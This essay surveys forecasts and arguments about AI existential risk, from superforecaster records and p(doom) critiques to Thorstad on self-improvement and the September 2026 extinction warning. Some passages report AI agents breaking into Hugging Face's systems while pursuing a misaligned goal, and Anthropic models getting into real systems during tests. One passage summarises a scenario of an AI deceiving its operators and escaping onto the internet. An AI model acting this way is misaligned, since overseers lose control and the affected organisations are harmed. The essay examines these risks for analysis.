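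A concerned participant might put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, a gap of 24 points. She sees a 60% chance of a dangerous finding, and her estimate would rise to 35% with the finding and fall to 10% without it. He sees a 10% chance of the finding, and his estimate would rise to 6.4% with it and fall to 0.4% without it. The gap would grow to 28.6 points with the finding and shrink to 9.6 without it. The expected gap is 21 points by her probabilities and 11.5 by his. If they had agreed on how likely the finding was, the expected gap would have stayed at 24 points.

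The sceptics were mostly unmoved by theory but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without any. The Hugging Face break-in was roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for, although an AI breaking into a company's computers falls short of one copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates now would show whether the sceptics respond to such evidence in the way they predicted.

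Most other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned participants' best questions were about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The near-term economic effects of AI, though widely discussed, made poor cruxes for both groups. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Some people may follow their friends, but a trusted colleague's change of mind is also a sign of new evidence.

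### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups' forecasts were also closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. The sceptics spread this risk over the whole millennium, while the concerned participants put most of it before 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median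 sceptic expected this in 2450.

The agreement over a thousand years is weak evidence about the danger, because nobody has a record of forecasting that far ahead. But it does show that most of these sceptics didn't consider an AI disaster far-fetched. They mainly thought it would take much longer and was unlikely to cause total extinction. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

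Concerned participants and sceptics still disagreed widely about the risk this century when the outcome included catastrophes that some people would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to general worldviews. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. But predicting a break with the past requires some theory, so this may reflect the position they were defending more than a general preference for such arguments.

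### Whose judgment has earned trust?

The best reason to trust the sceptics was the superforecasters' record, which consists mostly of questions that resolve within two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by then, including four about AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what AI achieved.

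| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But both were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

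Todd (2026), a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, scored a wider range of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and events the leaders predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

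Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

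The scenario *AI 2027* predicted the pace of AI progress well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed their scenario described, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own scenario, but Todd also ranks it among the most accurate forecasts.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticised the 2022 tournament, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". He points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that both keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

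These errors aren't independent. A person who underestimates how fast AI will improve will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue, so a dozen bad forecasts may reflect one mistake. It was still an important mistake, and it should reduce people's trust in superforecasters on questions about AI and slightly increase their trust in the specialists on how fast AI will improve.

### Accuracy about progress and accuracy about catastrophe

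Someone who underestimated AI progress has not necessarily underestimated the danger. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on whether AI systems will pursue goals that harm people, whether anyone will notice in time, and how governments will respond, none of which can be inferred from a high score on FrontierMath. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they correctly predicted that it would have no large effect on employment or total economic output by now. Slow effects on society may matter as much to a forecast of catastrophe as fast progress in mathematics.

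The LEAP experts' answers give a rough idea of how much the mistake about pace matters. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. Multiplying the 2023 sceptics' 0.12% by five gives 0.6%, still far below the other group's 20%. The two definitions of catastrophe differ, so this is only an illustration. But the sceptics already expected powerful AI by 2100, so most of the disagreement must have been about what would happen once it arrived.

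The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants in the 2022 tournament held different views on long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This is a weak test, because it covers 38 questions on several subjects and the participants differed little in skill. Still, outsiders have no reason yet to prefer either side's estimate of existential risk because of its short-range record. For the same reason, company leaders' good forecasts of progress don't make their p(doom) figures reliable.

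### Should officials use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think officials should not use such estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. They use the phrase "feelings dressed up as numbers" for estimates that rest only on a forecaster's personal judgment.

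They argue that a track record, which could otherwise justify trusting someone's judgment, cannot show skill at judging very rare events. Two forecasters might both know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their forecasts differ only about one time in a hundred. On a common logarithmic scoring rule, the second forecaster scores about 0.01 points worse each time they differ, or 0.0001 points worse per forecast overall. Chance alone makes scores vary by about 0.3 points from one forecast to the next, so it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell reliably who was better.

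Exaggerated probabilities can be easier to detect than this example suggests, because nearly all of its forecasts are about events that aren't rare. Suppose a forecaster gave 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million. By her estimates, about ten of them should have happened, but almost certainly none would. A test made up only of rare events could expose large exaggerations like this. But it wouldn't show that skill at judging, say, plane crashes and earthquakes carries over to AI, so their complaint about the lack of similar events still applies.

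Narayanan and Kapoor also think estimates of AI risk are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it and because a high p(doom) can signal loyalty among people who work on AI safety. They deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. They think a government needs reasons it can explain to citizens before it imposes a burdensome restriction such as a ban on releasing AI models openly.

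They do support forecasts of AI milestones, where a track record can build up. They also say that anyone who uses the risk estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because forecasting experts have generally outperformed specialists. The institute's results weaken that advice, since superforecasters did no better than specialists overall and did worse on all four AI questions.

A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would make things worse. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. This is a strong reply to their policy advice, though it doesn't make the risk estimates more reliable. The burden of proof is also less one-sided than they suggest, because a government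 that lets companies build dangerous systems exposes citizens to a risk they may reasonably reject.

Another defence is that officials can't avoid forecasting. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that hearings and workshops on AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but that speakers rarely state the beliefs they start from. Numbers let people see those beliefs and how they change. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, just a vaguer one. But stating a guess precisely doesn't make it better founded, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people will trust it more because it is a number.

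Even with a reliable probability of catastrophe, an official wouldn't know what a policy would achieve. Suppose forecasters think catastrophe is more likely if governments impose strict rules on AI. That wouldn't mean the rules cause harm, since governments might impose them only after something alarming has happened. Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, which describe what tends to occur together, from causal ones, which estimate what an action would change. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that the risk from AI without safety measures is hard even to define, because companies try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons.

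How much the estimate of extinction risk matters depends on what a policy would require people to give up. Suppose a safety measure would remove one hundredth of the risk. In a world of 8 billion people, it would save an expected 16 million lives if the risk is 20%, and 96,000 if it is 0.12%. A cheap measure, such as better security at AI companies, could be worth its cost on either estimate, so an official could adopt it without deciding which group to believe. If the true risk is one in a million, the same measure would save an expected 80 lives, and even a modest cost might be too high. Stopping AI development would also mean giving up medicines and other benefits, so the case for it depends much more on which estimate is right.

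## Text analysis of the arguments on each side

People who decline to give a probability still give reasons, and many of these are recorded in interviews and articles. In 2026, two teams analysed large collections of these arguments. One found that optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, questions that researchers can investigate. The other found that most academic papers on AI catastrophe make bold claims with little support, and concluded that officials should not prioritise these scenarios.

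### Premises and roots

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman interviews researchers, executives and writers, usually for two to three hours. The models first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and decided on a final version. There were five types of premise:

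- A factual premise describes what is or was the case, for example that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely.
- A forecast describes what will happen, for example that superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- A causal premise links a cause to an effect, for example that AI assistants will shield people from manipulation by other AI systems.
- A definitional premise fixes what a term covers, for example that claims nobody can test are speculation and not science.
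- An evaluative premise calls something good or bad, for example that replacing human company with AI is undesirable.

The models also filled in premises that an argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. Guests left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person, gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these (82%) as conflicting, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The two sides therefore mostly contradict each other, even though many of the guests have never debated the subject together. In the podcast's debate about AI and human relationships, only 26% of such pairs conflicted, because optimists and pessimists were often talking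 about different things.

For each conflicting pair, the models looked for premises that could not both be true and classified each disagreement as root or derivative. Suppose Ann expects AI to improve slowly and therefore thinks governments will have time to write rules, while Ben expects fast progress and thinks they won't. Their disagreement about rules derives from their root disagreement about pace, because if they agreed about pace, they would have no reason left to disagree about rules.

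| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The baseline is each type's share of all the premises in the two arguments. If people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two columns would match. Forecasts caused more than twice their baseline share of root disagreements, and facts caused only half of theirs. All the differences except the one for definitions are too large to be due to chance, even after allowing for each conclusion appearing in many pairs.

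Speakers often cite facts because everyone accepts them, so the low number for facts is not very surprising. Koçak and colleagues also found low numbers for facts in the debates about jobs and relationships. The high number for forecasts is more distinctive, since it also appeared in the debate about jobs but not in the one about relationships. Values accounted for about 30% of root disagreements over relationships, so the method can apparently detect a conflict of values. The 2023 project that brought sceptics and concerned experts together also traced their disagreement mostly to forecasts and mechanisms.

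### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun told Fridman that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Roman Yampolskiy told him in a later episode that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements between the two arguments and classified three as roots:

- **A forecast.** LeCun expects AI to reach the intelligence of a cat and then climb further, so that developers can add safeguards at each step. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
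- **A causal claim.** LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy thinks an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance to do so.
- **A factual claim.** LeCun points out that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy denies that this history applies to a disaster from which nobody recovers.

In the models' analysis, the other four disagreements stem from the forecast about gradual progress. One of these is over analogies. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine.

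Agreeing on the forecast probably wouldn't settle those four. Yampolskiy argues that a system that rewrites itself must go a hundred years or more without a serious error. That would be just as hard if the system had arrived slowly. His conclusion and LeCun's may not conflict. Engineers can't guarantee that no aircraft will ever crash, but flying is safe enough for most people. LeCun could likewise accept that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and still consider the risk manageable.

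The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether AI could fail in a way that nobody can recover from. If it could, an accident rate acceptable for aircraft would be far too high for AI. The causal and factual roots of the disagreement are both versions of this question, so the models may have counted the same root twice.

### How far to trust the models' coding

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked them against summaries that models had also written, and didn't check how the models compared arguments or identified roots. On existential risk, the first two models both agreed with the final classification of a disagreement as root or derivative 72.5% of the time. They both found the same conflict in exactly the same premises about 60% of the time. Even full agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy, because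 language models often make the same mistakes.

The arguments come from people one host chose to interview, many of them technologists. The models compared statements made years apart, and a guest who saw no path to human-level AI in 2019 might have said something else in 2026. Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons guests gave. They don't claim that these reasons are why the guests hold their views, and they did not assess whether any premise is true.

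None of the five types covers disagreements about what counts as good evidence, which is a more serious problem for judging plausibility. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk are untestable and contradict themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific course of events in which an AI deceives its operators, finds security holes and escapes onto the internet. The models labelled their dispute about testability "factual", although it is largely about what standard a claim must meet before anyone should take it seriously. Nordmann and Roache disagreed about the same thing. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their table therefore probably understates how often people disagree about standards.

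The models also catalogued the mechanisms that each side relies on. The most common pessimistic mechanism, in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, was a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that leave no place for humans. The most common optimistic one, in ten arguments by ten speakers, was the lack of a credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Another six arguments held that AI would have no urge to dominate, because people design it, whereas the human urge to dominate came from evolution. Only about four of the optimists' arguments relied on bottlenecks or physical limits, such as the years it takes to build data centres.

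### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, consider this neglect of physical and social limits one of the main faults of the academic literature. On September 27, 2024, they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 publications, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 of the other 188 after reading the abstracts, and 81 of those after reading them in full. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

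The researchers found that many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and tests that machines might win. They object that success in a closed game doesn't show general ability. Many papers also tie the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire either. It is fair to criticize those papers for this, but the criticism doesn't affect the usual argument for a takeover, which requires only a system that plans well and has the wrong goal. A system can plan well without being conscious, as chess programs that beat people do.

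The arguments also often used numbers that look more precise than the evidence allows. One paper estimates that building AI from language models could cut the likelihood of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. Another sets 5% as a threshold for the risk from creating powerful AI. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make the people who give them look like experts and pressure others to act. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about p(doom) figures. However, a vague warning can create just as much pressure.

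Bareis and colleagues' most important finding is that almost none of the papers discuss what AI depends on, including chips, energy, investment, regulation and the companies that own the infrastructure. In most of them, AI grows more capable by itself. One exception compares uncontrolled AI to the corporate economy, which already steers people's behaviour in pursuit of a return on capital. Bareis and colleagues also cite Nordmann's "if and then" objection, and conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

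They report most of this in words such as "many" and "almost no", without counts, so a reader can't tell whether 30 or 70 of the 81 papers rely on a comparison with humans.

### Trying out their checklist

Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a list of questions for judging a scenario. The table condenses the list and adds what each question can help assess. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

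| Question | What the answer bears on |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence of progress come from games and benchmarks? | Plausibility |
| Does the author equate human and machine abilities, or rely on consciousness? | Plausibility, if the conclusion depends on it |
| Does the argument switch from AI to AGI, and what would show that AGI had arrived or that people had lost control? | Plausibility |
| Does the author assume steady, exponential or uncertain growth, and treat superhuman AI as inevitable? | Plausibility |
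| Does the author present catastrophe as something people can calculate? | How far to trust the numbers |
| Does the scenario include economic, material and political conditions? | Plausibility |
| What metaphors, tone and imagery does the author use? | Presentation |
| Does the author or their organisation gain from attention to AI? | Motive |

The checklist is useful because it exposes gaps in optimistic arguments as well as pessimistic ones. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gets a mixed result. He defines dangerous systems partly by their superiority to humans, uses an analogy with chimpanzees and multiplies probabilities. But his argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious, and two of his six premises concern the incentives to build such systems and the pressure to deploy them. The gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues does better because it consists almost entirely of economic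 and political conditions. LeCun's reassuring scenario does worse than either. It relies on an analogy with turbojets and a forecast about AI assistants that don't exist yet, and LeCun worked for Meta, which develops AI, when he described it in an interview.

A scenario's result on this checklist isn't enough to judge how likely the scenario is. Suppose someone in 2021 had extrapolated from benchmarks and predicted that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The prediction would have done badly on several of these questions, but it would have been right. The checklist identifies conditions that an author has left out, but someone still has to find out whether those conditions would stop the scenario.

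Questions about tone and motive do not directly bear on plausibility. A warning may be correct even if it is lurid or the person giving it profits from it. Motives are also easy to misread. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's statement to Fridman that the whole idea is unfounded speculation.

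### What the search left out

Bareis and colleagues chose indexed publications because they expected strict standards there. They acknowledge that this excluded some views, and mention critics of existential risk who publish elsewhere. But many people who take the risk seriously also publish elsewhere. Research on how AI systems deceive their developers or resist correction often appears in preprints, conference papers and company reports, and a technical paper on a misspecified goal may never use the words "existential risk". So although the review is good evidence about one part of the academic literature, it is weak evidence about the best case for concern.

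The review's search was also too early to include the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025, one of the most detailed accounts of how a catastrophe might depend on wages, taxes and lobbying, or the later Hugging Face break-in. The UN panel did not need to decide whether the agents involved in the break-in were conscious to conclude that they had pursued a misaligned goal. AI agents that finish a day's programming work are also better evidence of general ability than the games and tests that Bareis and colleagues criticise.

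Their point about material conditions still holds. Anyone who proposes a scenario in which AI becomes vastly more capable within weeks has to explain where the chips and electricity come from.

### Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most developed argument of this kind in their sample. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves would quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to how fast the claim requires AI's intelligence to grow after that.

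Bostrom modelled this growth with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence (*I*) rises, and sets it equal to 1/*I*. With constant effort, intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which is exponential growth. If the AI also contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, the rate eventually grows with *I*². On Bostrom's numbers, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

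Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. But Thorstad points out that chips were getting harder to improve, since the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 and companies kept the trend going only by spending far more.

He gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow explosively for long:

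- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster.
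- Energy, factories and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has produced at best steady, linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

Rapid growth can also stop. In 1960, researchers extrapolated the growth of the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026.

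#### Two weak points

Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities takes three times as much research as the one before, but also quadruples the research that AI can do in a month. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. If the monthly research only doubles each time, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the effect on progress depends on whether the difficulty or the amount of research grows faster, which has to be measured.

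Thorstad's argument from performance depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and METR has since supplied a candidate. It found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. Thorstad could reasonably reply that an AI that completes tasks twice as long isn't twice as intelligent. But a system can be dangerous because of what it can do, whether or not anyone can measure its intelligence.

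#### Evidence from 2026

AI now does part of the research that improves AI, so people can begin to measure the process Thorstad doubted. AI companies hold most of the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. According to the review, a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic has not made public.

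In November, after seeing internal data, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

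This is evidence against the view that rising difficulty or scarce resources would already be slowing AI down. Capital, which Thorstad expected to run short, has been plentiful, as Anthropic's stock-market debut shows. But progress at twice the earlier speed is far from a thousandfold increase in 18 months, and it is compatible with bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled how work other than coding could hold research back, though he was giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else can go faster, even instantaneous coding would only double output. To speed research up further, AI would have to take over work in the other half, including choosing what to study and recognising which results matter.

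In its abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position that fits this evidence well, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Thorstad has not changed his mind. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded for Into AI Safety in October 2025, he complained that defenders of the hypothesis retreat to weaker versions when challenged. The middle position is one of these weaker versions, but it still matters for safety, because a safety test that takes six months could become useless if models improve substantially in three, even without an intelligence explosion.

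Thorstad also argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe without an intelligence explosion has more to prove. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals can compete with it and governments have time to respond. Those who still predict catastrophe must then show how ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and influence, could give AI permanent control over humanity, and he thinks Carlsmith has not shown this in enough detail. He adds that if the danger is far off, later generations will be better placed to deal with it. That point is much weaker now that AI is speeding up its own development. His demand for detail still stands, because measurements of how fast AI improves don't show how an AI system would defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

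## The extinction warning of September 2026 and its reception

Thorstad complains that people who predict catastrophe rarely explain in enough detail how it would happen. In September 2026, a warning with almost no such detail reached a far larger audience than the careful arguments had.

### Six days in September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted his best-known claim, that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives sound calmer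 in the press than in private.

Less than ninety minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that Marks was speaking for himself, not the company.

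Coxon's first post had 70 million views by the next day's evening news and more than 150 million by Thursday. TNW's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* collected the reactions. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, said that rapid acceleration in AI's abilities could very soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was a reasonable estimate. On Thursday, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with government could deal with any harms.

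In Congress, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to halt its stock-market listing until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Elon Musk, despite his own high p(doom), called the warning a "psy-op".

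Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 calling for slower development. According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

### How the claim changed as people repeated it

Coxon described what developers believe could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own probability for the ten years to 2036. People soon mixed the two up. The presenter of PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) attributed Hubinger's 10% to Coxon, and paddo's summary moved Hubinger's estimate to "this decade". Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site that translated an American essay about the episode, changed Coxon's "end of the decade" to the end of the century. Someone could reasonably consider extinction by 2030 far-fetched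 and extinction by 2100 plausible, so these errors could change a reader's judgment.

Nolan compared Hubinger's number with the 10% median that AI Impacts got when it asked researchers about losing control of AI. But that question had no deadline, and it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The LEAP expert panel's forecast is a better comparison. Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least twice that probability to a much worse outcome in less than half the time, so his estimate is far from typical.

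Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that a 10% estimate can express enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, while other people hear it as a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had said that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The public has understood the size of the number correctly, but Hubinger's estimate rests on his judgment rather than on the tests and past failures that would support an aircraft engineer's.

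### Do the developers really believe it?

Coxon's claim that developers fear AI will cause extinction could be true even if AI poses no risk of it. Much of the argument about him is relevant only to whether he reported those fears honestly and accurately.

Coxon was in a good position to know what his colleagues thought. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, accepts his testimony on this point in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), but sees less reason to think that people at AI companies know much about how the world works outside their technical field. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios that he had spent four months at Anthropic, and most of his three years in the industry were at OpenAI.

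According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. This is fairly good evidence of sincerity, because someone motivated by money would probably have waited, but it does not rule out every selfish motive. He kept his shares in OpenAI, so he could still profit if talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, as some critics claim it does. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he was also considering a career in independent commentary, which publicity would help.

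The best evidence of what the developers believed came from the colleagues who spoke up, since each could report their own view. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, agrees with Coxon.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion, and Sacks has long accused it of using frightening claims to promote its models and win rules that suit it. Marcus thinks the developers mean what they say, though he also thinks investors put in billions more every time someone warns that AI will kill everyone.

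Some sceptics had interests too. Michael's department was fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use of the company's models, and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that in August a judge struck down the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as retaliation. Lazarus's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) reports that months earlier Michael had accused Amodei of having a "God complex". Michael's dismissal of the warning and Anthropic's own warnings both need independent evidence.

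Shared beliefs also make the colleagues' agreement weaker evidence about the danger itself. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), the essay that Huxiu translated, traces the warning to a 25-year-old online subculture whose members now work at AI companies, safety organisations and the foundations that fund them. In Huxiu's summary, the people who assess AI and the people they assess belong to the same core circle of 40 or 50 people who know each other. Duncan recommends compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside oversight. Lambert likewise thinks life inside these companies distorts people's forecasts.

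If Hubinger and Marks learned to fear AI from the same arguments and friends, their agreement is like Lohn's example of several experts who all rely on the same evidence. It still confirms that people at Anthropic hold the belief, but it adds little evidence that the belief is true.

### Is the danger real?

The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to the danger itself, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models also got into real computer systems during tests. The companies confirmed these incidents, so nobody has to rely on Coxon's word for them.

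Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues that the incidents involved one narrow kind of system. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport), he describes agents that had hacking tools, no guardrails on the underlying model, and few checks on their actions, and that ran for days without supervision. Millions of programmers use ordinary coding agents, and OpenAI found no severe incidents when it scanned tens of millions of records of their work. Newport concludes that companies could stop building the dangerous kind without losing much revenue.

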